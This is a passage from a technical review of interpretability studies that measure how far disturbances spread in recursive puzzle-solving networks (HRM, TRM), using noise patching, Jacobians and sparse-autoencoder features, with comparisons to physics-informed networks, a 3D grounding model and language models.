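Another of Miyanishi and Morimura's measures suggests that the derivatives also favour the box. They divide the average influence between cells in the same segment by the average between cells in different segments, then divide by 1 + ℓ. For K_L in HRM on Sudoku, this gives 4.66, so the ratio before the final division is about 4.66 × 1.289 = 6.0. The same-segment average includes each cell's influence on itself. If the segments are the nine boxes, self-influence alone would produce a ratio of about 4.5. The rest of the ratio would mean that about .20 of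 the influence from other cells comes from cells in the same box, twice the share expected by chance.

Miyanishi and Morimura propose that noise gave a different result because sensitivity to Sudoku's constraints is a collective property of the whole representation, which individual features and finite disturbances don't reveal. This may be true of sparse features, since removing one direction leaves the others in place. It is less convincing for noise, which changes all 512 numbers in a row at once. Weak noise acting on the same path as the derivatives would reproduce their column preference. The noise did not, which suggests that the response is not proportional to the noise at the strength they used, or that the two methods measure different paths.

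To calculate their intervals for noise, they resampled pairs of cells as if the 6,480 pairs were separate observations. Pairs with the same source cell come from the same disturbances, so they are likely to vary together, and these intervals also need to be read with some care. For the derivatives, they resampled whole puzzles, which better indicates how much the result would change with a new set of puzzles.

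The near-chance result for noise affects the interpretation of HRM's Sudoku score. If .10 of the change outside the source cell falls in the rest of its box, the relation between the score and the source share s is

.374 = s + (1 − s) × .10

which gives s = .274/.90 = .304. Of the total score of .374, about .304 would be change at the source cell and .070 would be change in the other eight cells of the box. Over 80% of the apparent box locality would therefore be change that never left its cell. The other eight cells would have changed no more than any eight cells elsewhere in the grid. The same calculation gives a source share of .301 for L, from its score of .371.

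This is an inference, because Miyanishi and Morimura don't publish the source share. It also combines two analyses that may not measure exactly the same quantity. The main score uses the size of the change in activations, while the breakdown uses the mean "impact" of one cell on another, taken from averaged heatmaps. The impact is probably the same measure, since their other heatmaps for these channels show differences in activations, but they don't define it explicitly.

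The two analyses also average differently. The main score is calculated as a ratio for each source cell, and the ratios are then averaged. The breakdown adds up the changes from all source cells before calculating shares. Suppose half of the source cells each change the other cells by a total of 100, with 10 of that in the box, and the other half by a total of 5, with 3 of that in the box. Adding the changes first gives a box share of 13/105 = .12, close to chance, while averaging the separate shares of .10 and .60 gives .35. A twentyfold difference in total change seems unlikely in HRM, where every row has the same norm and receives noise of the same strength, but clues and blank cells could well differ somewhat.

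"Near chance" is not exactly .10. If the box share outside the source cell were .15, the inferred source share would be .26, and if the box share were .20, the source share would be .22. Even then, the source cell would account for more than half of the score. The derivatives give same-site shares of similar size for HRM on Sudoku (.289 for L and .205 for H), though they may follow a different path.

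The most likely interpretation is that HRM keeps much of a disturbance in its own row and spreads the rest without favouring the box. This is a kind of locality, but it differs from sending information to the other cells that share a constraint. Miyanishi and Morimura describe H as writing information "within nearby cells or same-segment units", which covers both kinds, but their Sudoku breakdown mainly supports the first.

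### Comparing HRM with TRM

Miyanishi and Morimura say that the concentration is strongest in TRM. This is true of the within-H scores on mazes and ARC-AGI, but on Sudoku TRM scored lower than HRM (.193 versus .374). They also suggest that sharing weights between H and L changes how local and global influence appear. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of shared weights because the networks differ in many other ways.

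HRM and TRM differ in their training methods as well as their number of layers. According to Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, HRM's training calculates derivatives only through the last update of each module, whereas TRM's includes all the L updates since the previous H update. TRM also uses a running average of its weights to reduce overfitting. Any of these differences could affect how far noise spreads.

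H and L can develop different roles even when they share weights. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) studied a network that, like TRM, uses one Transformer to update both states and adds the puzzle only when updating L. They report that the two states take on different roles in both Sudoku and mazes. So TRM's gap on mazes, .580 for H and .032 for L, is plausible, and it may arise because only L's update includes the puzzle.

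A difference in architecture may be a simpler explanation for TRM's low extra share at the source on Sudoku, which is .09, compared with .57 on mazes and .64 on ARC-AGI. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) lists the standard TRM for Sudoku as a version with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) in place of attention, while the standard versions for mazes and ARC-AGI use attention. The MLP combines the 81 cells with fixed weights, whereas attention weights depend on the contents of the rows. Miyanishi and Morimura don't specify which version they tested on Sudoku. If it was the standard one, their Sudoku result differs from the other two in architecture as well as task.

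*What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) tested the MLP and attention versions on the same 2,000 Sudoku puzzles. The MLP version solved 74.6% and the attention version solved 73.1%. Measuring locality in both would be a fairly easy way to see how the mixing layer affects it in two networks of nearly equal accuracy.

HRM and TRM are much further apart in accuracy. Miyanishi and Morimura acknowledge that they compared released checkpoints instead of training networks to equal accuracy, and make no claim about which design is better. The accuracy gap still complicates the comparison of locality, because a network close to a correct answer may respond to noise differently from one that is stuck. The 74.6% for TRM's MLP version is also well below the published 87.4%, so checkpoints of the same design can differ considerably in accuracy.

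The ARC-AGI scores are the least comparable. HRM's score of .619 comes from ARC-AGI-2 and TRM's .754 from ARC-AGI-1, which contain different tasks and have different baselines. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* reports that HRM's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 is 5.0%. Unless Miyanishi and Morimura selected tasks that HRM can solve, its score was measured mostly on computations that ended in a wrong answer. There is no independent intervention to compare it with, since Rodrigues and Kang used only probes and sparse features on ARC-AGI.

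All the locality scores come from this one study. The 95% intervals show how precisely it measured the average over examples, but not how much the scores would vary if someone retrained HRM or TRM from a different random start. A narrow interval such as .370 to .377 can therefore overstate the certainty about HRM as a design. Miyanishi and Morimura have released their code and recommend a graphics card with at least 6 GB of memory, so other researchers could repeat the measurements on the public checkpoints with modest hardware. Retraining TRM on mazes would take about 40 hours on one A100, a larger card.

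## What sparse features can and cannot show about locality

A locality score measures how far a change travels from one cell, but not what the change represents. Sparse features may help with the second question. For example, a feature that is active only along one corridor of a maze is a clue to what the network represents there. Miyanishi and Morimura use features as a source of readable hypotheses, and use noise to test how far effects reach.

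### Zeroing one feature

They train the SAEs on activations from the same moment as in the noise test. Then they set one feature's coefficient to zero and measure the effect. Apart from the SAE's own approximation error, removing feature j changes the row at site u to

z[u] − c[u] d

where d is the feature's direction and c[u] is its coefficient at that site. The change occurs at every site where the feature is active. They rank the features by the total effect of removing them, and calculate how much of each feature's effect falls inside one segment of the puzzle. A segment is a corridor in a maze, a box in Sudoku or an object in ARC-AGI.

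The two clearest examples come from HRM. Removing one feature mainly affects a pair of corridors in a maze, and removing another mainly affects a pair of Sudoku boxes. Many other features with large effects are harder to interpret because their effects are balanced across segments or fit the segments poorly.

Even the clear examples need some caution, because the rules of Sudoku define single boxes as units but not pairs of boxes. A feature also has no source site, so nothing in the puzzle determines which boxes should count as its region. Picking the two boxes with the largest effects would be circular. If nine boxes had random effects between 0 and 1, the top two would contain about 38% of the total on average, compared with 22% for two boxes chosen in advance.

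Across all features, Miyanishi and Morimura report that HRM has more local features in L than in H on mazes, while the features for Sudoku and ARC-AGI are mostly balanced. They give no counts for the maze result and no threshold for calling a feature local. The maze result seems to contradict the noise test, where H was at least as local as L for both networks on every task. The derivatives for HRM on mazes also indicate that information flow is more local in L than in H, so both the derivatives and the sparse features conflict with the noise test in this case.

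### Why features and noise can disagree

Both results can be correct, because the two methods differ in five ways:

| | Removing a feature | Adding noise at a site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | One direction, at every site where it is active | One row, in all 512 dimensions |
| Disturbance | Coefficient set to zero | Gaussian noise of calibrated strength |
| Reading | Scores for the possible symbols in each cell | Activations in H or L |
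| Region | A corridor, box or object, or a pair of them | The area around the source site |
| Cases | Features with the largest effects | Source sites, except those that cause no change |

The locality result depends most on whether the unit being changed is a row or a feature. Suppose a network passes no information between cells, so each cell's answer depends only on its own row. Noise in one row changes only that row, and the locality score is 1. If the route has 115 cells, 12 of which form a corridor, a feature that is equally active in those 12 cells has its whole effect in the corridor, while a feature that is equally active in all 115 has only 12/115, or about 10%, of its effect there. The first feature looks local and the second looks global only because of where each was active before the experiment.

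Conversely, a network can have local features and still spread noise widely. Suppose each row has one direction that affects only its own cell and another that affects every cell on the route. A feature aligned with the first direction will look perfectly local, but noise disturbs both directions. If noise changes the source cell by 1 through the first direction and all 115 cells by 0.1 each through the second, the total change is 1 + 11.5 = 12.5. The source cell and its two neighbours account for 1.3 of this, so the locality score is .10. L in HRM could therefore contain many local features and still be no more local than H under noise.

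The disturbances also differ in size. If a feature's direction has length 1 and its coefficient is 3, removing it from a row moves the row by 3. In HRM, noise with σ = 1 moves a row by about 22.6. The two disturbances can spread differently if the network's response isn't proportional to their size. Setting a sparse coefficient to zero is less artificial than setting a whole row to zero, because most coefficients are already zero in an ordinary run.

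Miyanishi and Morimura measure how Sudoku features affect the logits, which are the output layer's scores for each symbol, in every cell that isn't a clue. Their main analysis uses the more general term "ablation impact", which is presumably the same measure. Noise can change a row in directions that the output layer ignores, which affects the noise score but not the logits. L affects the output only through H, so an L feature's effect on the logits depends on how H responds, while the within-L noise score doesn't.

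The two methods are particularly hard to compare on mazes because they count different regions as local, so the same spread of change can look local by one method and fairly broad by the other. If removing a feature affects 12 cells along a corridor, all of the effect counts as local to that corridor. If noise in one of those cells changes all 12 equally, only the source cell and the cells one step away count as local, and the score is 3/12 = .25.

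Miyanishi and Morimura rank features by their total effect, which may also bias the selection towards features that are active in many cells at once. They do not choose source sites by the size of their effects. Counting local features gives each feature equal weight, whereas noise produces a larger change wherever the network is more sensitive. If L had 80 weak local features and 20 strong global ones, most of its features would be local, but most of its response to noise would be global.

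### How to make the two methods comparable

An experiment could remove these differences one at a time. The experimenter would choose a network and task, such as HRM on mazes, and fix the regions in advance. For a source site v and a feature that is active there, the experimenter would compare an undisturbed run with four others:

1. Remove the feature at v only.
2. Remove the feature at every site where it is active.
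3. Add noise at v, scaled so that it moves the row as far as removing the feature did.
4. Add noise at v at the usual calibrated strength.

Runs 1 and 3 disturb the same row by the same distance, so any difference between them must come from the direction of the disturbance. Runs 3 and 4 differ only in strength. Moving a row of 512 numbers by a distance of 3 requires noise with σ = 3/√512 ≈ 0.13. Comparing runs 1 and 2 would show the effect of disturbing many sites at once, but the region for run 2 would have to combine the regions around all the sites where the feature is active.

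In every run, the experimenter would record the activations and the logits, and calculate the shares in the same way. To avoid favouring features with large effects, the experimenter would choose at random from the features active at v. Each feature should be removed by subtracting its contribution from the original row, because rebuilding the whole row from the SAE would add the SAE's approximation error.

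The experimenter could then repeat all four runs for H and L. If removing features at single sites still made L look more local, while noise of the same size made H look more local, the features would be directions that behave differently from the rest of the row. If L no longer looked more local after single-site removal, the original result would mainly reflect where L's features are active. The experiment would take four extra runs for each pair of site and feature, which is little compute for a network of HRM's size.

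### Correlations with the Jacobian

Miyanishi and Morimura compare the locality of features with the locality calculated from the Jacobian at each position. The correlation would be 1 if one measure increased exactly linearly with the other, and 0 if they had no linear relation.

| Network | Task | Positions | Correlation (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | Maze | 10,966 | .008 (none given) |
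| HRM | Sudoku | 8,100 | .478 (.459 to .496) |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | 2,652 | .152 (.111 to .193) |
| TRM | Maze | 114 | .016 (−.126 to .207) |
| TRM | Sudoku | 8,100 | .026 (.005 to .047) |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | 1,768 | .510 (.471 to .546) |

At the highest correlation, .510, one measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other (.510² = .26). For HRM on mazes, the correlation is nearly zero, even though L appears more local than H by both features and derivatives. The two methods can therefore agree on the average for a state but disagree about which cells are local.

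The correlations don't follow an obvious pattern. HRM has a moderate correlation on Sudoku and TRM has almost none, but TRM has the higher correlation on ARC-AGI. The figure for TRM on mazes may come from a single maze, since one route on Maze-Hard has more than 110 cells. The 8,100 Sudoku positions are 100 puzzles of 81 cells each. The interval for HRM is about as narrow as it would be if all 8,100 cells were independent, but cells in the same puzzle are likely to be related, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

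Two measures of the same property can also correlate weakly because the measurements are unreliable. Miyanishi and Morimura could check this by splitting each set of measurements in half and correlating the halves. A correlation of .008 would still be hard to explain by unreliability alone, unless at least one of the measures were almost entirely noise.

They do not report a correlation between the feature results and the noise-patching results, which we would need to decide whether a readable feature predicts how far a disturbance at a site will spread. The closest they come is the Sudoku breakdown by constraint, where features and noise both gave results near chance. For features, they zeroed the 30 H features and 30 L features with the largest effects, one at a time, and averaged the shares. This average could hide specialized features, because the mean could still be close to the expected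 10% if one feature affected only the box and others avoided it.

### Top features against random ones

Rodrigues and Kang tested whether HRM relies on a small group of features. They zeroed the 50 features with the largest activations and compared the result with zeroing 50 random features. This tests a different kind of locality, whether the computation is concentrated in a few features rather than where its effects fall on the grid. The test is still relevant here because we learn little about how HRM solves a puzzle from a readable feature if removing any other feature does as much harm.

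They measured cell accuracy on 300 Sudoku puzzles, the share of valid routes on 300 mazes, and the accuracy of coloured cells on 150 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The changes are in percentage points:

| Network and task | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM, Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 | .43 |
| HRM, maze | −2.99 | −3.35 | .18 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 | +1.27 | +1.28 | .94 |
| Retrained HRM, usual method, Sudoku | −1.59 | −1.37 | .39 |
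| Retrained HRM, full derivatives, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 | .93 |

(Their appendix gives slightly different figures for the random features on Sudoku, −3.42 with p = .22.)

Removing the top features did not do significantly more harm than removing random ones in any of these comparisons. Rodrigues and Kang thought HRM's usual training might be responsible, since it calculates derivatives only through the last updates in each pass. They therefore trained two new copies on Sudoku, one with the usual method and one with derivatives through all the updates in a pass, and tested both on the same 200 puzzles. Removing features did far more damage in the copy trained with full derivatives, but removing the top 50 was still no worse than removing the random 50.

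Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is distributed and that their SAEs do not isolate a small set of crucial features. This could be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears from the table. They remove features by encoding the state with the SAE, zeroing the chosen coefficients and rebuilding the state from the rest, so the results for both groups include damage from the SAE's approximation error. They report no control that rebuilds the state without removing features. If rebuilding alone lowered accuracy by 29.6 points in the retrained network, both groups would show about the same drop even if the features hardly mattered.

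Two other results make this a serious possibility. In one SAE with 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, only about 6 of the 50 would have been active more often than that, and removing the other 44 would have changed very little. It would be surprising if removing those 6 did as much harm as removing the 50 features with the largest activations, unless most of the harm came from something else. (Rodrigues and Kang may have drawn only from active features, in which case this argument doesn't apply.)

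The harm on Sudoku also changed erratically with the number of features removed:

| Features removed | Top features | Random features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

Removing 32 features did more than three times as much harm as removing 50, whether the features were top-ranked or random. Whatever caused the jump seems to have affected both groups equally. With 16 features, removing the top-ranked ones did significantly more harm than removing random ones, by 0.95 points, which is some evidence that the ranking picks out features that matter. This difference disappeared with larger groups.

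Defenders of sparse features can also object that Rodrigues and Kang ranked features by the size of their activations, which doesn't measure their effect. A feature with a coefficient of 8 in every cell might contribute the same constant to every puzzle, while one with a coefficient of 0.5 might determine which digit goes in a cell. Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge that this ranking may be the wrong one for HRM, and suggest ranking features by their estimated effect. Miyanishi and Morimura ranked features by the effect of removing them, so this objection doesn't apply to their examples, but they give no comparison with random features.

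A different ranking would not necessarily make the features easier to interpret. Rodrigues and Kang correlated each feature in H with ten facts about a Sudoku cell, such as whether the cell was a clue or repeated a digit in its box. They called a feature specialized if its best correlation was more than twice its next best, and found none. The feature most closely related to box violations had a correlation of .41 with them and .40 with another fact. Calling it a "box feature" would be misleading, even if removing it mostly affected one box.

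### Scores that find features do not predict their effects

The problem with ranking by activation is more general. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares two ways of evaluating features in language models. A discovery score measures how a feature's activity varies with the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, for example by a correlation. An intervention measures what happens when an experimenter changes the feature.

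Discovery scores computed from ordinary runs can't replace an intervention. Suppose two activations, a and b, are always equal in ordinary runs, and one network outputs a while another outputs b. Both networks produce the same observations, so every discovery score must be the same for both. But if an experimenter raises a by 1 and leaves b alone, the first network's output rises by 1 and the second's doesn't change.

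Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention shifts the average activation partly in a direction where the observed activations never vary, the observed data are compatible with any effect of the intervention, positive or negative. The proof allows the network's response to differ by a linear function that is zero on all the observed data. More examples help only if they vary in the missing direction.

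For a network whose weights are available, the missing information can come from derivatives. Guo and colleagues define a feature's attribution as

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

where Δ is the change that the intervention makes to the activations, ∇F contains the derivatives of the output with respect to those activations, and E is the average over inputs. The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Calculating the derivatives takes one backward pass through the network for each input, so an experimenter can estimate the effects of many features without removing each in turn.

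The tests covered eleven tasks on four language models (GPT-2, two versions of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1). In one example, a Gemma model assigns a probability of 34.9% to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. This example was chosen after the main analysis, but the overall results are consistent with it. When removing a feature had any effect, predictions from derivatives got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%, counting a prediction of no effect as wrong.

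Part of the probe's failure is relevant to locality, because the probe read only the last token of each prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had an appreciable estimated effect when removed, although the probe predicted little or none. Almost all of these features were never active at the last token, so their effects reached the answer from other positions. Where a feature is active can therefore be a poor guide to where its removal has an effect, at least in a network with attention.

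Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task and removed them on prompts they had not used for the selection. The features selected by attribution had larger average effects than those selected by correlation for every combination of model and task. Attribution estimates effects from derivatives, which describe small changes, so its estimates are less reliable for large ones. When Guo and colleagues added a feature at five times its largest observed activation, the predictions were off by more than half for most features.

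This method would make Rodrigues and Kang's test fairer. They could rank HRM's features by attribution on one set of puzzles, then remove the top 50 on another set and compare the effect with that of removing 50 random features of similar activity. If removing the top features still did no more harm than removing the random ones, and a control showed that rebuilding the state did little damage, the case for a distributed computation would be much stronger.

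### Compact features in networks that solve equations

The strongest evidence that features can have compact effects comes from a different kind of network, the physics-informed neural network, which takes a position and a time and returns a physical quantity, such as temperature. Its training penalizes outputs that violate a known equation. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs with 512 features on the 128 activations of such networks' last hidden layer. They covered six equations, with three separately trained networks for each.

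They measured how compactly each feature affects the output with a quantity called the energy spatial footprint, or ESF80. It is the smallest fraction of the points in space and time that contains 80% of the total change when the feature is removed. If the change were the same everywhere, the footprint would be .80. If it were spread evenly over a tenth of the points and zero elsewhere, the footprint would be .08. (The formula printed in the paper would give about .80 for nearly any feature, so this follows the definition in words.)

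For the heat equation, removing an SAE feature affected a small part of the domain (average footprint .165). Removing a principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary most, typically affected most of the domain (average footprint .700). The first three numeric columns give average footprints, and the last gives the footprint of the chosen features minus that of other SAE features with similar average activity.

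| Equation | SAE | Sparse linear dictionary | Principal components | Chosen minus matched features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | .165 | .278 | .700 | −.025 |
| Burgers | .374 | .341 | .585 | +.005 |
| Allen–Cahn | .476 | .412 | .576 | +.043 |
| Convection, slow | .366 | .423 | .546 | +.049 |
| Convection, fast | .373 | .292 | .745 | +.125 |
| Schrödinger | .179 | .312 | .406 | −.013 |

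The features are also interpretable. Patil and colleagues compared each feature with physical quantities calculated from separate solutions of the equations, so the network was not compared with its own output. For the Schrödinger equation, one feature was active along a diagonal stripe that followed a moving wave, with a correlation of .83. Removing the feature changed the network's output along the same stripe. Miyanishi and Morimura's examples of corridors and boxes are less convincing because they lack a comparable external standard for what a feature represents.

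SAE features were more compact than principal components for all six equations. But in Patil and colleagues' table, the sparse linear dictionary, which allows negative coefficients, was more compact than the SAE for three equations, although their text says the SAE had the smallest footprint every time. They say a negative difference in the last column means the chosen features are more compact than the matched ones. By that rule, the matched features were more compact for four of the six equations. So compact effects seem to be common among SAE features in general, not specific to those that track a physical quantity.

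There is also a simple reason for the compactness. The output of these networks is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so removing a feature changes the output at each point by

Δu(x, t) = c(x, t) × w

where c(x, t) is the feature's coefficient at that point and w is a fixed number. The effect is zero wherever the feature is inactive and proportional to its coefficient everywhere else. SAE training pushes most coefficients to zero, and on average only 15% to 28% of the features were active at a given point. A principal component is rarely exactly zero, so its footprint is almost bound to be larger.

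These networks also calculate each point separately, so changing the activations for one position and time cannot affect the output at any other. Adding noise at one point would therefore always give a locality score of 1. PhysSAE shows that features can divide a domain in a physically meaningful way, but it can't show how far information travels, because none travels between points.

In HRM and TRM, where information moves between cells, it could be useful to compare a map of a feature's activity with a map of the effect of removing it. Suppose 90% of the activity lies in one corridor, but only 50% of the effect does. Much of the effect must then have travelled out of the corridor. If both shares were 90%, the apparent locality could just reflect where the feature was active. Miyanishi and Morimura report only the share of the effect, so we can't distinguish these possibilities for their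 features.

SAEs trained on the same network may also find different features. Patil and colleagues trained three SAEs with different random starts on each network and matched their features as closely as possible. The average cosine between matched directions was only 0.35, and about 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. They argue that the compactness of the effects is more stable than the features. If so, researchers can still study the distribution of footprints, but should be careful about treating an individual feature as a basic part of the network.

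### Features that enter or leave after an intervention

Removing a feature can also change which other features are active later in the network. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in small language models with TopK SAEs. These SAEs compute a score for every feature, keep the k highest positive scores as coefficients and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the scores can switch one feature off and another on.

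Suppose the last place goes to a feature with a score of 3.00, just ahead of another with 2.99. If an intervention lowers the first score to 2.98, that feature's coefficient drops from 3.00 to 0, and the other feature's coefficient rises from 0 to 2.99. Together, the two coefficients change by √(3.00² + 2.99²) ≈ 4.24, although the first score changed by only 0.02.

Li zeroed one feature at a time in five pairs of public SAEs, each pair covering two consecutive layers. In 74% to 89% of cases, the later layer's SAE selected a different set of features. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients.

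Predictions based on derivatives usually assume that the same features stay active. Li corrected for this assumption by adding the predicted changes to all the scores and selecting the top k again. In one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

Although the corrected coefficients predicted the features better than the uncorrected ones, they predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li rebuilt the activations from each set of coefficients and tested how accurately they predicted the change in the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with its subject. The features that entered and left implied a larger change in the activations than had occurred in the model. Much of the apparent change came from the SAE's selection rule.

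The same kind of switch could distort a test of locality. Suppose noise changes the coefficients by 2 at the source site and causes this switch at one distant site. The source's share of the total change would be 2/(2 + 4.24) = .32 if measured by coefficients, but 2/2.02 = .99 if measured by scores before the selection. The coefficients would make most of the change appear to be away from the source, even though almost all of it was still there.

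Miyanishi and Morimura avoid this problem in their main test by measuring changes in the activations themselves. Their SAEs also use a penalty to keep coefficients small, and the paper doesn't mention a TopK rule. In a public pair of SAEs where every feature with a positive score stays active, Li found that features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because their coefficients grow or shrink gradually. Anyone who uses TopK features to describe how a disturbance spreads should therefore calculate the locality score from the activations and use the features only to suggest what the change at each site might be about.

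## The test outside puzzles: 3D scenes and text

Miyanishi and Morimura also tried their test on a network whose sites are objects in a room. Unlike in a puzzle, nothing specifies which objects are neighbours, so "near" has to mean a distance in metres. Other researchers have measured how far a change spreads through text, where the obvious measure of distance is the number of tokens.

### How MTU3D finds an object

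*Move to Understand a 3D Scene* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MTU3D, a network that guides a robot through a building in search of something. It receives colour and depth images from a moving camera, the camera's position, and a goal such as "find a red chair". It divides each image into segments and turns them into object queries, each a list of numbers describing one object and its position in the room. When a new query's bounding box overlaps an old one's, MTU3D merges the two queries.

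A Transformer then compares the goal with every stored object and with places where the explored area borders the unexplored. It scores each one, and the robot heads for the one with the highest score. Matching a description to an object is called grounding. Zhu and colleagues train the perception part first (Stage 1), then train the grounding part on its output (Stage 2).

Miyanishi and Morimura tested MTU3D on 30 scenes from ScanNet, a collection of scanned real rooms. ScanNet's 3D reconstructions supply the distances between objects, though MTU3D itself doesn't need a finished reconstruction.

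They describe what they measured in several ways. In the main text, they call MTU3D an "occupancy-transformer" and mention changes in its scene-completion or occupancy predictions. But in Zhu and colleagues' design, the occupancy map only helps to find unexplored areas. In an appendix, they say that the task is grounding, and a figure there shows the change in each object's activations. Only this last description fits their definition of the locality score.

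### Near and far in metres

The region for a source object contains the objects within a fixed radius. Miyanishi and Morimura give the average number of neighbours within this radius as about seven in one place and about five in another. The baseline, .359, is the share of all pairs of different objects that count as near. With seven neighbours, this implies about 7/.359 = 19.5 other objects per room. The region therefore contains over a third of the other objects in a typical room, which is coarse compared with three cells on a maze route.

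A fixed radius also gives some objects more neighbours than others. A lamp alone in a corner may have none, and if the score leaves out the source object, the lamp's score is 0 however its effect spreads. Miyanishi and Morimura show two objects with scores of about 0 and describe their effects as broad, but from the scores alone, these objects could instead have no neighbours within the radius.

Distance in metres doesn't account for walls, so two objects on opposite sides of a wall can count as neighbours. It also doesn't distinguish a cup standing on a table from one hanging in the air beside the table. Miyanishi and Morimura acknowledge that contact, viewpoint and uncertainty would need separate choices.

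A more serious problem is that nearby objects are often alike. If damage to one dining chair mainly changes the other dining chairs, the cause could be their similarity rather than their closeness. Comparing the effect on nearby chairs with the effect on equally similar chairs across the room would distinguish the two explanations.

### Local at the entrance, no preference further in

Miyanishi and Morimura found a moderate bias toward near objects at the point where the object queries enter the grounding module. The first layer's attention had a locality score of .438. When they damaged one object's query, .479 of the resulting change fell on near objects. These values are 1.2 and 1.3 times the baseline of .359.

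How much the .479 means depends on whether it includes the source object. The baseline leaves the source out, since it counts only pairs of different objects. If the score includes it, a source share of .19 would be enough to produce .479 with the rest spread evenly over the room:

.19 + .81 × .359 = .48

For two example objects in an appendix figure, the locality scores are .64 to .66, but the share of the change reported within the radius is .73 to .95. These measures differ, although the caption describes them as matching. Both could be correct if the locality score excludes the source object and the other measure includes it. The .479 would then be evidence that effects reach neighbouring objects, whereas HRM's scores on Sudoku mostly weren't evidence of effects on neighbours.

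Deeper in the model, Miyanishi and Morimura examined four layers of what they call the unified encoder. Attention and derivatives still favoured near objects there, but an intervention called recovery patching gave scores near the baseline in all four layers. Several checkpoints of MTU3D showed the same pattern.

### Corruption and recovery

The .479 comes from corruption, in which the experimenter damages one object in a clean run and records which other objects change. In recovery, the experimenter starts with a damaged run, restores one object's clean activation at a chosen layer, and records which objects move back towards their clean values.

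Corruption and restoration can give opposite results in the same network. Suppose a network labels a table as a dining table only if it has detected both of the chairs beside it. Damaging one chair removes the label, so corruption shows a strong effect on a neighbour. But if the damaged run has lost both chairs, restoring one doesn't bring the label back. If either chair is enough for the label, damaging one leaves the label in place, while restoring one after both are lost brings it back.

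The timing of a restoration also matters, because damage at the input can spread through every later layer. If the table's row takes in information about a chair in the first layer, restoring the chair's row in the third layer may be too late, because the table's row already holds the damaged information.

A recovery score at the baseline also means only that whatever came back was not biased toward near objects; something may still have come back. If almost nothing did, dilution would make the score unreliable, and Miyanishi and Morimura report no equivalent of the self-drop for MTU3D.

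So the null result for recovery doesn't contradict the positive one for corruption. Its conflict with the derivatives is harder to explain. If a network responds in proportion to a disturbance, restoring an object at some layer changes the others exactly as much as damaging it there by the same amount, but in the opposite direction. Both scores would then agree with the derivatives. Since the recovery score didn't, the damage was probably too large for a proportional response, or the recovery was too small to measure.

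Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that MTU3D's spatial bias "does not compound into causal locality through encoder depth". This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They report corruption at the entrance and recovery inside the encoder, but not corruption inside the encoder, which would show whether damage there stays nearby.

### Did the .479 come from zeroing?

Miyanishi and Morimura state how they calibrated their noise for puzzles, but for MTU3D they give no noise strength and say in the main text only that they corrupted one object's feature. The appendix figure more specifically shows a "zero-ablated" source object, and its caption links the measure to the bar chart for "Exp 1" in the main text. The main text has no experiment with that name, but its only bar chart for MTU3D is the one that contains the .479.

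The .479 therefore most likely comes from zeroing, not noise, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The caption has mismatched scores and gives a radius of five neighbours instead of seven, so the figure could come from a different run. An overview diagram also describes the intervention for all the networks as finite noise.

If the intervention replaced activations with zero, the general objections to doing so apply. Zeroing an object's query also leaves the object in the list, where other objects can still attend to it unless the network masks it. An attention score of 0 becomes a weight proportional to e⁰ = 1, which may be more or less than the object received before.

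### Does recursion explain the contrast?

Miyanishi and Morimura argue that local changes spread to the whole puzzle in HRM and TRM because the networks apply the same updates repeatedly, and they cite MTU3D as a contrast. But MTU3D also differs from the puzzle solvers in its task and training, its sites are objects, and its regions are far larger relative to the whole. The interventions differ too, with calibrated noise in one case and recovery and (probably) zeroing in the other. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

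It isn't clear that TRM and MTU3D differ, since both could be described as local first and broad later. In TRM on mazes, a change in H stays mostly near its source within a cycle and has spread along the route by the next. In MTU3D, damage at the input affects near objects more than far ones, but deeper in the network this difference disappears.

There is also some doubt about what recursion does in HRM. Ren and Liu found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with only one blank cell, which should be the easiest kind if repeated updates built up a solution gradually. They attribute this to instability, since HRM doesn't reliably stay at a solution once it has reached one.

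A better test would keep the task and change only the recursion. A full TRM pass on a maze runs through 30 layers, so one could train an ordinary 30-layer Transformer, with separate weights in every layer, to about the same accuracy on the same mazes. One would then add the same calibrated noise to both networks at matching depths. If changes in the ordinary Transformer were also local at first and broad later, depth alone would explain the pattern.

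### How far a typo reaches

Language models offer a further check, because most are ordinary Transformers without TRM's repeated passes. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far the effect of a typo spreads in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. To measure the effect at the typo itself, they used typos that didn't change the number of tokens in the word.

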